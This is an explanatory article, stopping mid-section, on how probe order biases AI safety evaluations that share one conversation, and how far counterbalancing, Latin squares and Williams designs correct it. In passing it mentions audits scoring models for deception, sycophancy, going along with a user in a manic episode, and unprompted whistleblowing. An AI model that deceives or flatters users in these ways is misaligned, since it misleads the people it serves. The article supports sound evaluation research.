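# Order effects in safety evaluations that share one context, and whether counterbalancing removes them

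## What it means to test a model with several probes in one conversation

A safety evaluation of a language model gives the model a set of questions, requests or staged scenarios, called probes, and scores each response by a rule. Developers and government institutes run these evaluations to estimate how often a model helps with something harmful, or misleads or flatters a user. An evaluator can start a new conversation for each probe, or put several probes in the same conversation so that the model's input for each later answer includes the earlier probes and answers.

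Surveys and clinical trials have the same problem, because a person's answer to one question can also depend on the question before it. Researchers usually vary the order across participants so that its effects cancel. Whether this works for a language model depends first on what carries over from one probe to the next.

### What the model receives

A chat model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software builds this sequence from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's messages and the model's replies. When the user sends a second message, the model receives the whole sequence again with the new message at the end. OpenAI's guide *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* likewise says that the programmer sends the full history every time.

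Both companies also offer to store the conversation so that the programmer doesn't have to resend it. The earlier turns are still part of the model's input, though, and OpenAI bills for all of them at every step. Anthropic lets programmers insert replies that its model Claude never wrote, so an experimenter can choose the model's first answer and see whether the second changes.

Nothing else persists, unless a product has a memory feature that carries material from one conversation into another. Careful testers switch such features off. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), for instance, the researchers used a battery of personality questionnaires and disabled memory and carry-over between items wherever the interface allowed it.

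A fresh context is a new conversation that contains only the system prompt and one probe. A shared context is a single conversation that contains several probes in sequence, with all earlier turns visible to the model.

Suppose an evaluator has two probes. In probe A, a borderline request, the user claims to have lost the key to a filing cabinet and asks how to pick the lock. Probe B asks whether the model would admit a mistake that the user would never discover. If A comes first, the model answers B with the lock-picking request and its own reply already in the context. That reply may be a refusal that treats the user with some suspicion, or it may be a page of instructions. If B comes first, the lock-picking request follows a question about integrity and, very likely, a reply promising honesty, so a request that would look routine alone may look like part of a test.

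The model answers the first probe in a fresh context, with only the system prompt before it. The first probe can therefore influence the model's answer to the second, but not the other way around.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) isolated one part of that influence, the model's own earlier answer. The experiment used six yes/no questions about each of 120 entities. For chess, these included whether it is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong put one question to the model, wrote either "Yes" or "No" into the model's turn, and then asked a second question about the same entity, so the two versions differed by a single token. In 22 open-weight models, that token shifted the odds of a "Yes" to the second question, and the direction of the shift depended on the pair of questions. The prompt contained no instruction to be consistent. However, both versions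 contain the first question, so the comparison doesn't measure how that question itself affects the second answer.

### Which evaluations share a context, and why

Much standard safety testing uses one conversation per item. Inspect, the open-source evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), does this by default. Its datasets consist of samples, and UK AISI's *Solvers* page says that each sample has its own chat history, which starts from that sample's input. An evaluator can extend this history. In an example from UK AISI's *Tutorial*, the model may ask for a hint about the capital of Australia, and the code then adds the hint to the same conversation and calls the model again. An evaluator could use the same technique to ask ten unrelated probes in a row, but would have to write that loop deliberately.

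Questionnaires are given in more varied ways. The prompt template in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) holds a single item. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) compares that approach with putting the entire questionnaire in one prompt, which needs fewer calls but risks less attention to each item. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) present *QSTN*, a software package for giving questionnaires to models. It supports both forms and a third, which asks the questions in successive turns of one conversation. They measured the tokens and time each form used with 16 survey questions and Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. The token counts below are for one simulated respondent, and the times are for running all 7,530 respondents three times.

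| How the model gets the questions | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one prompt | 1 | 723 | 142 | 1 h 35 min |
| Each in a fresh context | 16 | 4,288 | 288 | 3 h 22 min |
| One after another in one conversation | 16 | 8,216 | 288 | 9 h 29 min |

Evaluators most often cite cost as their reason for sharing a context, but these figures support that reason only when all the questions go in a single prompt. Asking turn by turn took almost twice as many input tokens as using fresh contexts, because every call resends all the earlier turns. With a stateless interface and the same system prompt throughout, asking turn by turn will use more input tokens for any set of questions. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), a study of models as judges, reports that production systems often run many items through one conversation "to save tokens", but this can save tokens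 only when one call returns several answers.

Kreutner and colleagues recommend the single prompt as a default when the description of the respondent is long, partly because it brought the simulated answers closer to those of real groups of respondents in most of the larger models. Closeness to real answers is a sensible criterion for imitating a human survey, but it is not evidence that the single prompt recovers the answers a model would give to each question alone.

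Safety evaluations often use a second model to grade the first one's output. When the grading is batched, the grader also answers many probes in one call. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes the usual practice, in which the prompt lists many items and the model returns a verdict on each. It cites work by Pipal and colleagues in which batches of 25 to 100 items cut token costs by more than 80% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The accuracy loss can be larger. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), batching lowered the judges' accuracy in seven of eight settings.

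Items batched in one prompt share more context than items in a conversation, because the model reads all of them before giving its first verdict. No item gets a fresh context. Xie and Alanwar point out that when the model judges the twelfth item in a batch of 25, it has already read the other 24 and written eleven verdicts. For ambiguous items, they advise putting one item in each prompt and caching the repeated instructions (the provider stores them so the model doesn't have to process them again), which recovers most of the saving from batching.

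The word "batch" causes confusion here because it also refers to batch processing, a service providers sell that lets a customer submit thousands of requests together. According to Anthropic's *Batch processing* page, the system handles each request in a batch independently, so an evaluator can use the service and still give every probe a fresh context.

Automated audits share a context for other reasons. The best documented is Petri, which Anthropic created and Meridian Labs now develops with UK AISI. In Petri, an auditor model plays the user and invents the surroundings for the target, which is the model under test, and a third model judges the transcript. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* guide lists more than 170 starting scenarios, up to 30 turns for each, and 38 dimensions the judge can score. In one scenario, the auditor plays someone at the start of a manic episode who wants to empty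 a savings account and drive to Nevada, and keeps adjusting its approach to see whether the target goes along.

Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* page explains that the target's input consists of its own conversation and its tools. Each scenario therefore begins in a fresh context, and probes share context only within a scenario. The auditor chooses each message based on the last reply and can also return to an earlier turn. Because the auditor improvises the sequence, an evaluator has no fixed list of probes to reorder. The judge scores the whole transcript and does not normally produce a rate for each message.

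Some audits put several probes in one conversation because they test how a model responds to follow-up questions. A single message can't show, for example, whether a model gives way after three rounds of pressure. Some researchers also share a context to study the link between two probes. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions and then gave them a task that tested the corresponding behaviour, once in the same message thread and once in separate ones. Within one thread, stated intentions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) correlated with behaviour at 0.47. In separate threads, that correlation collapsed. An evaluator who had only the first result might have concluded that the questionnaire was a good predictor of the model's behaviour in deployment.

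The remaining reason is realism. People use chat models in long conversations, and Anthropic revised Petri in 2026 partly to make its audits look more like ordinary use. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) took 180 real conversations and had a model answer the last message of each twice, once with the earlier turns and once without. In an estimated 44.7% of cases, a judge model rated the two answers as different enough to change what the user might do. Tannenbaum collected only one answer per condition, so some of these differences may be random variation. The result is still a fair reason to test a message together with the conversation it came from. It does not support placing a question about honesty after an unrelated one about locks, which few users would do.

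### Terms for the effects of order

An order effect is any change in a model's answers caused by the order of the probes. One kind, carryover, is a change in the answer to one probe caused by the particular probes and answers before it, such as a more guarded reply about honesty after a refusal. The other kind, a position effect, depends only on how late a probe comes. For example, a model might answer more carelessly at the tenth turn on every topic. In clinical trials, this is called a period effect.

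Counterbalancing means using several orders so that each probe appears equally often in each position. With two probes, half the conversations run A then B and the other half run B then A. A crossover design applies the same idea in medicine by giving every patient all the treatments, in an order that differs between groups. A washout is a break or reset between treatments, meant to remove the influence of what came before. Drug washouts take time, and the right length can be hard to know. A chat model without a memory feature can be reset immediately by starting a new conversation.

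Trial designers accept the risk of carryover because patients differ, and comparing each patient with himself removes those differences from the result. This reason largely doesn't apply when an evaluator tests one model, because every new conversation starts from the same model, as though a trial could give each drug to an untreated copy of the same patient.

The order of probes is separate from the order of answer options within one probe. Many models favour an option because of its place in the list. Kreutner and colleagues report that one small Llama model chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it was listed last rather than first. According to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), sensitivity to format can change the conclusion of a safety test, for example on whether a model shows social bias. Position bias also appears in a fresh context, so starting a new conversation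 does not remove it. UK AISI's documentation for Inspect describes a setting that shuffles the options within each question, but this leaves the order of the questions unchanged.

### Levels and contrasts

An evaluator may use the same set of answers to estimate a level or a contrast. A level is the rate for one probe, such as how often the model explains how to pick the lock. A contrast is the difference between the rates for two probes. Suppose that in fresh contexts the model helps with the lock 60% of the time and promises to admit its mistake 90% of the time, a contrast of 30 points. If sharing a context raises both rates by five points, the measured levels are 65% and 95%, which are both wrong, but the contrast is still 30 points.

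Conclusions in research papers often depend only on how scores differ between conditions. Anthropic's 2025 release of Petri included an experiment on whistleblowing, in which models that found signs of wrongdoing at a fictional company could report it on their own initiative. The researchers changed one feature of the scenario at a time and compared the scores. Removing the model's permission to act independently gave the lowest score, or close to it, in every model they tried. This finding is based on differences between scenarios, so it would still hold if an error shifted all the scores equally.

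The main results of the same release were levels, which were each model's scores for misaligned behaviour, deception, sycophancy and the encouragement of delusions, averaged over many scenarios. Safety reports mostly give levels because someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often it does the harmful thing. A contrast of zero between two probes doesn't show this, since the rate could be 1% on both or 60% on both. Rankings of models also depend on levels. Anthropic placed its Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 on misaligned behaviour, but that small gap could disappear or reverse if earlier turns changed one model's scores more than the other's.

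## What counterbalancing cancels with two probes, and what it leaves

Running two probes in both orders gives the correct difference between their average scores if each probe shifts the other's score by the same amount on average. The averages themselves are still wrong unless that shift is zero.

### Averaging over the two orders

Let a and b be the fresh-context rates of probes A and B. Let c(BA) be the shift in A's rate when B comes first, and c(AB) the shift in B's rate when A comes first. Both shifts are averages over many conversations, measured in percentage points, and either can be negative.

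An evaluator runs half the conversations with A first and half with B first. Only the second answer in each conversation contains a shift.

| Order | Rate for A | Rate for B |
|---|---|---|
| A then B | a | b + c(AB) |
| B then A | a + c(BA) | b |
| Average of the two orders | a + c(BA)/2 | b + c(AB)/2 |

Each probe comes second in half the conversations, so its average includes half the shift caused by coming second. Counterbalancing therefore halves the error in the level compared with always asking the probe second, but adds an error compared with always asking it first.

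Subtracting the average for B from the average for A gives the measured contrast:

(a − b) + [c(BA) − c(AB)]/2

The expression in square brackets is the carryover gap. If the gap is zero, the contrast is correct, however large the two shifts are. The symmetry assumption is that the gap is zero.

### Two cases with numbers

Suppose a model helps with the lock-picking request (probe A) in 20% of fresh contexts and promises to admit its hidden mistake (probe B) in 50%. The true contrast is 30 percentage points.

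In the first hypothetical case, an earlier exchange on any topic makes this model slightly more agreeable and raises either rate by 10 points. The model helps with the lock 20% of the time when that request comes first and 30% when it comes second, for an average of 25%. For the question about the mistake, the rates are 50% and 60%, for an average of 55%. The difference between the two requests is still 30 points, but both averages are 5 points too high.

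Now suppose the content of the earlier exchange matters. After talking about honesty, the model accepts the story of the lost key and helps 30 points more often. After a lock-picking request, it is guarded and promises to admit the mistake 10 points less often. The averages become 35% for helping and 45% for promising, so the contrast shrinks from 30 points to 10.

| | Fresh context | Both shifts +10 | Shifts +30 (A) and −10 (B) |
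|---|---|---|---|
| Rate for A | 20% | 25% | 35% |
| Rate for B | 50% | 55% | 45% |
| Contrast, B minus A | 30 points | 30 points | 10 points |

The model helps with the lock 20% of the time in one order and 50% in the other, so the 35% average in the last column doesn't match its behaviour in either order. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes a similar problem with answer options. If a model picks an option by its letter and the evaluator swaps the letters in half the trials, the average score is near one half, which is also the score of a model with no preference. Publishing the rates for each order separately would expose the problem in both settings.

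The counterbalanced result is the midpoint of the contrasts that the two orders give separately. With shifts of +30 and −10, the order A then B gives a contrast of 20 points (40% minus 20%), and the order B then A gives zero (50% for both), so the midpoint is 10. Both orders err in the same direction here, and an evaluator who had used only A then B would have come closer to the true contrast. With two shifts of +10, the single-order contrasts are 40 and 20 points, and the errors cancel because they are equal and opposite. Counterbalancing avoids the risk of using only the worse order, but its result can be less accurate than that of the better order alone.

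The measured contrast reverses when the gap between the shifts is more than twice the true contrast and opposite in sign. If the shifts were +50 and −20 points, the averages would be 45% for A and 40% for B, and the evaluator would conclude that the model helps with the lock more often than it promises to own up. Two probes with identical fresh-context rates can also appear to differ.

Collecting more data doesn't remove the order effect that counterbalancing leaves. With shifts of +30 and −10, ten thousand conversations would put the estimate within about two points of 10, and an evaluator who looked only at the error bars would reasonably be confident in it.

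### The symmetry assumption in experiments on people

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, derive the same formula for surveys in which every respondent answers under two conditions. Their running example is a question about government spending, worded as "welfare" in one version and "assistance to the poor" in the other. If "welfare" is probe A, the treatment effect, which is the average difference in support between the two wordings, corresponds to a − b, and their carryover gap equals c(BA) − c(AB). Comparing only first answers recovers the treatment effect. Comparing only second answers gives the effect plus the whole gap, and pooling both gives the effect plus half the gap.

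In the reanalysis of 453 respondents, the wording effect on a three-point scale was −0.289 from first answers and −0.278 from the pooled data. The estimated gap was 0.021, and half of it accounts for the difference between these two estimates. In the invented case with shifts of +30 and −10, the contrast between B and A is 30 points from first answers, −10 from second answers and 10 from the pooled data.

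Liu and Zhang stress that this condition is weaker than an absence of carryover. Earlier exposure may affect every respondent, and some far more than others, provided that the two averages match. Similarly, an evaluator testing a model might write ten versions of each probe and find that some pairs produce a shift of 25 points and others none. The contrast averaged over all the versions is right if the average shifts are equal, but a claim about one particular version requires the shifts to be equal for that version.

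Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, state the symmetry assumption in terms of potential outcomes, which are the answers each participant would give under each possible sequence, including those the participant never gets. The baseline is the outcome without any earlier exposure, which for a model is the fresh-context rate. Carryover is the outcome after a given earlier condition minus this baseline. Symmetry means that the expected carryover is the same constant, C, whichever condition comes first. Second-period results under both conditions then include C, and subtracting one from the other removes it.

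They say the assumption can't be verified in advance, and point out that a counterbalanced experiment on people never observes the baseline for the second period. But an evaluator can measure a baseline for either probe at any time by starting a fresh conversation. Comparing second answers with that baseline shows how large each shift is.

Ho and Min also require that the two groups remain comparable in the second period. A diabetes drug might upset this by motivating patients to exercise, and a cancer treatment might do so by keeping alive patients who would otherwise have dropped out of the trial. The first probe can affect a chat model without memory only through the conversation, so anything it changes is already part of the shift. Dropout can still make the groups differ. If a safety filter ended some conversations after the lock-picking request, answers to the other probe would come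 only from the conversations the filter let continue.

Ho and Min illustrate asymmetric carryover with an invented opioid painkiller. Taking the placebo first has no effect on the drug period, but patients who take the drug first go through withdrawal during their placebo period, and the withdrawal pain is greater than the relief the drug gave. In their example, the regulator concludes that the drug makes pain worse, but their own definitions imply the opposite error, that the drug looks more effective than it is. If the drug lowers pain by 2 points and withdrawal adds 3 points during the placebo period, the pooled estimate is a reduction of 3.5 points. Asymmetric carryover can therefore exaggerate a contrast as well as shrink it.

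Symmetry is more plausible for some causes of carryover than for others. If an earlier exchange matters only because it makes the conversation longer or more relaxed, two unrelated probes might well shift each other equally. If its content matters, there is no general reason to expect a question about honesty to affect the response to a lock-picking request as much as the request affects the answer to the question. In Armstrong's experiment with yes/no questions, even the direction of the shift depended on which two questions the model received.

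### What the trial literature means by "no carryover"

Work on clinical trials describes the same error with different signs and definitions. Koner's *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* (2026) defines the carryover difference as the carryover from treatment A minus the carryover from treatment B. This is c(AB) − c(BA), the carryover gap with its sign reversed, so the usual estimate centres on the treatment effect minus half this difference.

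A statement that a trial had "no carryover" can also mean only that both treatments carried over equally. Shi and Ye (2024), in *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials*, define the absence of carryover as a second outcome that is the same whichever treatment came first. Both treatments could shift that outcome by 10 points and still satisfy the definition. This is harmless when comparing two treatments, which is nearly always the purpose of a trial. But an evaluator measuring how often a model helps with something dangerous needs each shift to be zero, and showing that the shifts are equal doesn't establish that.

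The answers to whichever probe comes first avoid the whole problem. In *Principled analysis of crossover designs*, Jiang and Ding (2025) consider estimates that are weighted combinations of the average outcomes in each order and period. They prove that with only the orders AB and BA, and no assumption about carryover, the difference between first-period averages is the only such estimate of the first-period effect that is unbiased. Trial statisticians dislike relying on it because, as Koner notes, discarding the second period removes the reason for running a crossover.

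Needing fewer subjects is a much weaker reason to use a crossover design with a model than with patients. Shi and Ye calculate that, if there is no carryover and all outcomes vary equally, a crossover trial needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many subjects as a trial that gives each subject one treatment, where ρ is the correlation between a subject's two outcomes. With patients and a ρ of 0.7, the crossover needs only 15% as many people. Conversations with one model don't differ as patients do, so without carryover ρ should be close to zero and the ratio close to one half. Each shared conversation supplies two answers, so the evaluator needs about the same number of answers either way. A counterbalanced design therefore risks bias without giving more precision per answer.

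### Adding a position effect

Suppose the model also becomes more compliant at the second turn, whatever came before, by p points. This raises the rate for A in half the conversations and the rate for B in the other half. Each average rises by p/2:

- A reads a + [c(BA) + p]/2
- B reads b + [c(AB) + p]/2

The p cancels when one probe's reading is subtracted from the other's. If p is 6 points and both carryover shifts are +10, the readings are 28% and 58%, and the contrast is still 30 points. An evaluator who always asked A first would have measured 20% and 66%, a contrast of 46 points. This cancellation is the main benefit of counterbalancing. Shi and Ye prove the equivalent result for trials, where a trend over time makes the treatment look better in one group and worse by the same amount in the other.

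The position effect cancels only if the two orders have equal weight. Suppose two thirds of the conversations run A then B, perhaps because the evaluator discarded some failed runs, and there is a position effect of 6 points but no carryover. Simply averaging all the answers to each probe gives 22% for A and 54% for B, so the contrast is 2 points too large. Liu and Zhang warn against this simple average, as do Shi and Ye. Calculating each probe's rate within each order and then weighting the two orders equally corrects the error, giving 23% for A and 53% for B.

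The position effect must also be the same for both probes. Ho and Min list this condition as "parallel trends". If the second turn raised compliance by 12 points for the lock-picking request and had no effect on the question about the mistake, the contrast would be wrong by 6 points even without carryover.

Two probes in two orders can't distinguish unequal carryover from unequal position effects. As Koner explains, the design yields four averages, which are enough to estimate four quantities. Three of these are the overall mean, the difference between the treatments and the difference between the periods. The fourth mixes unequal carryover with unequal position effects. The design also can't distinguish equal carryover from an equal position effect, so the two shifts of +10 in the earlier example could have come entirely from the turn number. The error in the contrast is the same in either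 case, so the distinction matters only for explaining the shift or designing it away.

### Percentage points and log-odds

So far every shift has been in percentage points, but a rate can't go below 0% or above 100%. A model that already helps 90% of the time can't help 30 points more often. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a study of how language models handle growing loads of instructions, gives this limit as its reason for using log-odds instead.

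The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of not getting it. A rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 50% means odds of 1 to 1. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Koner reports that trial statisticians mostly use this scale for yes/no outcomes.

There is some evidence that context acts on a model in this way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats the examples in a prompt as evidence for one way of behaving over another. It predicts, and finds, that the rate of a behaviour follows an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate, changing slowly near 0% and 100% and quickly in between. A single earlier probe is a much weaker influence than a long run of consistent examples, so this result is suggestive at most.

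If carryover does shift answers by a fixed amount in log-odds, equal influence produces unequal shifts in percentage points. Suppose the earlier turn makes the model more cautious and divides the odds of either answer by four. The rate for A falls from 20% to 5.9%, a drop of about 14 points, while the rate for B falls from 50% to 20%, a drop of 30. After averaging over both orders, the rates are 12.9% for A and 35% for B, so the contrast is 22 points instead of 30, even though carryover was symmetric in log-odds.

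*Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on statistical models of social networks, calls this kind of discrepancy a "mechanical" interaction because it comes only from the shape of the curve and the different starting points. Its size depends on those starting points and on the direction of the shift. If the earlier turn multiplied the odds by four, the same two rates would rise to 50% and 80%. Both shifts would be 30 points, so the contrast would stay the same, but only by coincidence.

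The mismatch can be larger for rare behaviour, which safety evaluators often study. If two probes have fresh-context rates of 1% and 50%, and the order effect again multiplies the odds by four, the rates rise to 3.9% and 80%. Averaging each probe's two rates gives 2.4% and 65%, a contrast of almost 63 points, while the true contrast is 49.

Carryover can also be equal in percentage points but unequal in log-odds. The two shifts of +10 points in the earlier example multiply the odds by 1.71 for A and by 1.5 for B. An evaluator who analysed those data in log-odds would find asymmetric carryover, and a contrast in log-odds would be wrong.

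Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they ask whether a treatment works equally well in two groups. *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) notes that an effect can be equal across groups on one scale and unequal on another. It also gives theoretical reasons to expect differences between rates to vary more across groups than odds ratios do. A contrast between rates needs symmetry in percentage points, which, by analogy, may be less likely to hold than symmetry in odds ratios.

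Changing the scale cannot remove every asymmetry. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes it vanish, and points out that no transformation can do this when the average effect reverses direction. Shifts of +30 and −10 go in opposite directions, so no scale that keeps rates in order can make them equal.

Symmetry almost never holds on every scale. In *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) study a related assumption in economics, that two groups would have changed equally over time without a policy. They show that it holds on all order-preserving scales essentially only if the groups were comparable to begin with, as under random assignment, if their outcomes were stable over time, or if the population is a mixture of those two cases. Their theorem concerns individual outcomes,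 and recoding a yes/no outcome with different numbers doesn't affect whether the assumption holds. But similar reasoning about rates leaves only two ways for symmetry to hold on every scale. Either both shifts are zero, so there is no carryover to cancel, or the two probes' rates match each other both in a fresh context and when they come second, so there is no contrast to measure. In every other case, an evaluator who relies on symmetry has to specify the scale on which it is supposed to hold.

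If the shifts are equal in log-odds, converting the rates to log-odds before averaging them recovers the contrast on that scale. When the earlier turn divides the odds by four, this gives the right answer, that the odds for B are four times the odds for A. Averaging the rates first gives 12.9% for A and 35% for B, and converting those averages gives a factor of about 3.6. Both results are ratios of odds, which don't tell a developer how many percentage points apart the two rates are.

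Small counts can also make a shift look smaller than it is. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a study of how far hints move the answers of reasoning models, simulated a constant shift in log-odds and estimated it from 500 trials per condition. The estimates were roughly level in the middle of the probability range and shrank near the ends. If a harmful answer appears in none of 500 conversations in either position, the estimated shift is zero, even if the true odds quadrupled between positions.

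## Ordering many probes: Latin squares, Williams designs and random orders

Two probes have two orders, and an evaluator can run both. Four probes have 24 orders, and ten have 3,628,800, which is far too many to run. Experimenters either choose a small set of orders that balances the features they care most about, or shuffle the probes separately for each conversation.

### Latin squares and Williams designs

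A Latin square for k probes is a set of k orders in which each probe appears once in each position. The simplest way to make one is to move the first probe to the end each time, which for four probes gives ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. As with two probes, a position effect that is the same for every probe then cancels in the contrasts between probes.

In this square, however, B comes straight after A in every conversation that doesn't start with B. Suppose A is the lock-picking request and it makes the model more guarded in its next answer. That effect falls only on B.

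A Williams design adds a second condition, that each probe comes straight after each other probe equally often. These four orders satisfy both conditions:

| Order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C | AB, BD, DC |
| 2 | B | C | A | D | BC, CA, AD |
| 3 | C | D | B | A | CD, DB, BA |
| 4 | D | A | C | B | DA, AC, CB |

Four probes form twelve ordered pairs, and each pair appears once in the last column. If the letters are placed on a circle, with A following D, the first order moves forward one letter (A to B), then two (B to D), then three (D to C). Each later order makes the same moves from the next starting letter, so every letter is followed once by each of the others.

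Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed how to construct such designs for k probes, using k orders when k is even and 2k when k is odd. Ten probes therefore need ten orders, while nine need eighteen. Three probes need all six possible orders.

Researchers already use these designs with language models. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) uses a Williams design to order the ten approaches to therapy listed in each prompt, which balances the options within one probe. In *StochasT*, Qing, Mao and Gong (2026) applied the same idea to successive turns, in which models answered several questions about one image. When the number of questions was odd, they added a filler request to describe the image to avoid doubling the number of orders.

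They also measured accuracy in fresh contexts and in the benchmarks' own question order. These are their averages over four sets of questions:

| Model | Fresh context | Benchmark's order | Balanced orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.5% | 58.2% | 57.3% |
| The same, trained further on conversations | 71.2% | 77.4% | 73.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.7% | 46.8% | 45.7% |
| The same, trained further on conversations | 61.5% | 68.5% | 61.8% |

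The balanced design spreads first-order carryover, the effect of the item immediately before, evenly over the questions, although Qing and colleagues describe it as eliminating that carryover. The balanced average is about two points above the fresh-context accuracy for both original models. In the last row, it is within 0.3 points of the fresh-context accuracy, while the benchmark's order gives an accuracy seven points too high, so most of that error came from the benchmark's particular order.

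### First-order and longer carryover

The usual argument for a Williams design depends on the assumptions that carryover comes only from the item just before and that it adds a fixed amount to the next result, whatever the next item is.

Even if both hold, contrasts can be wrong. Penn State's *Higher-order Carryover Effects* points out that a design of this kind still mixes unequal carryover into the differences between treatments, because no probe ever follows itself. Suppose the lock-picking request lowers the rate on the next probe by 10 points, the question about admitting a mistake raises it by 30, and two other probes have no effect. The request and the question are each affected by the other's carryover but never by their own. If their fresh-context rates are 20% and 50%, the design gives 27.5% and 47.5%, a contrast of 20 points instead of 30. With ten probes the contrast would be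 26 points, because each preceding probe would account for only a tenth of the average.

Trial designers can remove this error by repeating the last treatment in each sequence, so that each treatment also follows itself once. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* gives an example with five periods and four treatments. This is a poor solution for a chat model, which might repeat the answer it just gave to the same question.

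Penn State gives two reasons for usually ignoring carryover from treatments before the previous one. If carryover from the previous treatment is negligible, carryover from earlier ones usually is too, and the designs that would separate longer carryover from the treatments' own effects are cumbersome. The first reason makes sense for a drug that the body clears, but in a shared context the first probe and its answer are still in the model's input, verbatim, at the tenth probe. People can show long carryover too. Koner gives the example of customers who strongly dislike one product and then rate the next several lower, though by less each time.

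Temkit tested whether distance matters for models that judge code. Two small models made a judgement after fifty earlier ones, five of them skewed towards "no" and the rest evenly split. The rate of "no" shifted by 36 points when the skewed turns came first, 39 when they came last and 38 when they were spread out, and these differences are well within chance. Temkit concludes that position is irrelevant, but the five skewed turns may have had no effect anywhere, because fifty evenly split turns alone shifted the same two models by 30 and 45 points. Either way, five verdicts of "no" just before the test item had no more influence than five at the start, which is not what we would expect if only the last verdict carried over.

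An evaluator can balance more than the immediately preceding probe, but this takes more orders. Ten probes form 720 ordered triples, and one conversation contains eight of them, so covering each triple once takes at least 90 orders. *Experimental Designs Balanced for Pairs of Residual Effects* (1950) gives the same count, k(k − 1), for designs in which every pair of other treatments precedes each treatment. Balancing complete histories is impractical because each of the ten probes has 986,410 possible histories, counting the empty one, and a Williams design covers ten of them.

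Some of the trial literature disputes the second assumption, that an item has the same effect on whatever follows it. Kabaila and Vicendese (2011), in *The Performance of a Two-Stage Analysis of ABAB/BABA Crossover Trials*, agree with those who call it unrealistic. *Optimal cross-over designs for full interaction models* (2014) warns that it can bias estimates of treatment effects. Armstrong's yes/no experiment suggests that the assumption is no safer for language models.

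### Random orders, and how the error grows

Shuffling the probes separately for each conversation gives every probe an equal chance of every position and every history, but the resulting balance is only approximate. In ten shuffled orders of ten probes, a given probe has a 35% chance of never coming first. In 1,000 orders, it comes first about 100 times, give or take ten. Repeating a Williams design 100 times puts each probe first exactly 100 times, but each probe always has the same ten histories. An evaluator can get both exact balance and varied histories by randomly reassigning the probes to the design's letters before each repetition.

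Neither method restores a measured rate to its fresh-context level. The size of the error depends on how carryover builds up, and two simple models give a rough range.

Suppose first that one earlier probe of any kind shifts an answer by the full amount c, and that further probes add nothing. In a random order of k probes, a given probe comes first with probability 1/k, and its shift is then zero. Otherwise its shift is c. The average error in its level is therefore

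c(k − 1)/k

This is half of c for two probes and nine tenths of c for ten. Temkit found that five earlier turns shift judgements about as much as fifty, which fits this model better than one in which shifts keep adding up.

Now suppose that shifts do add up, and that each earlier probe contributes its own shift however far back it is. Any other probe comes earlier in half of all random orders, so on average it contributes half its shift. The error is half the sum of the shifts from all the other probes. If each of those shifts is s, the error is

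s(k − 1)/2

The table uses a full shift of 10 points for the first model and 2 points per earlier probe for the second.

| Probes per conversation | Answers free of carryover | Error if one probe gives the full shift | Error if shifts add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5 points | 1 point |
| 4 | 25% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 10% | 9 points | 9 points |
| 20 | 5% | 9.5 points | 19 points |

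In the first model, any Latin square has the same error as random ordering, because only how often each probe comes first matters. In the second model, a Williams design with an even number of probes also has the same error as random ordering. Its orders come in pairs that reverse each other, such as ABDC and CDBA, so each probe precedes every other probe in exactly half the orders. In the cyclic Latin square that starts with ABCD, however, A precedes B in three of the four orders.

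Adding probes to the conversation therefore usually makes the counterbalanced level less accurate, unless shifts in opposite directions cancel. Shifts also stop accumulating as a rate nears 0% or 100%.

Adding probes can also make contrasts less accurate. Suppose any earlier probe raises the rate of helping with the lock by 30 points and lowers the rate of promising to admit the mistake by 10. With two probes, as before, the contrast shrinks from 30 points to 10. With ten, the measured rates are 47% for helping and 41% for promising, so the contrast has the wrong sign.

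Using only the first answers wastes most of the data when there are many probes. An evaluator who runs 1,000 conversations of ten probes collects 10,000 answers, but each probe comes first in only about 100 conversations. For a rate near 50%, 100 answers give a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the evaluator had asked all 10,000 questions in fresh contexts, each probe would have 1,000 usable answers and a standard error of 1.6 points.

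### Adjusting for carryover by regression

An evaluator can also try to estimate carryover and subtract it, instead of relying on balance. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Cross-Over Designs* recommends this kind of adjustment for trials with more than two treatments. Applied to probes, the standard model, which Koner sets out, treats each result as the sum of the probe's own rate, an effect of its position, and a carryover term that depends on the previous probe and is zero in first position. Regression finds the values that best fit the data. If the other probes' rates are 5 points lower after the lock-picking request than elsewhere, the regression estimates the request's carryover at −5 points and corrects for it.

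The four-probe Williams design supplies 16 averages, one for each position in each order. From these the regression estimates ten quantities:

- four rates
- three position effects, relative to first position
- three differences in carryover between probes

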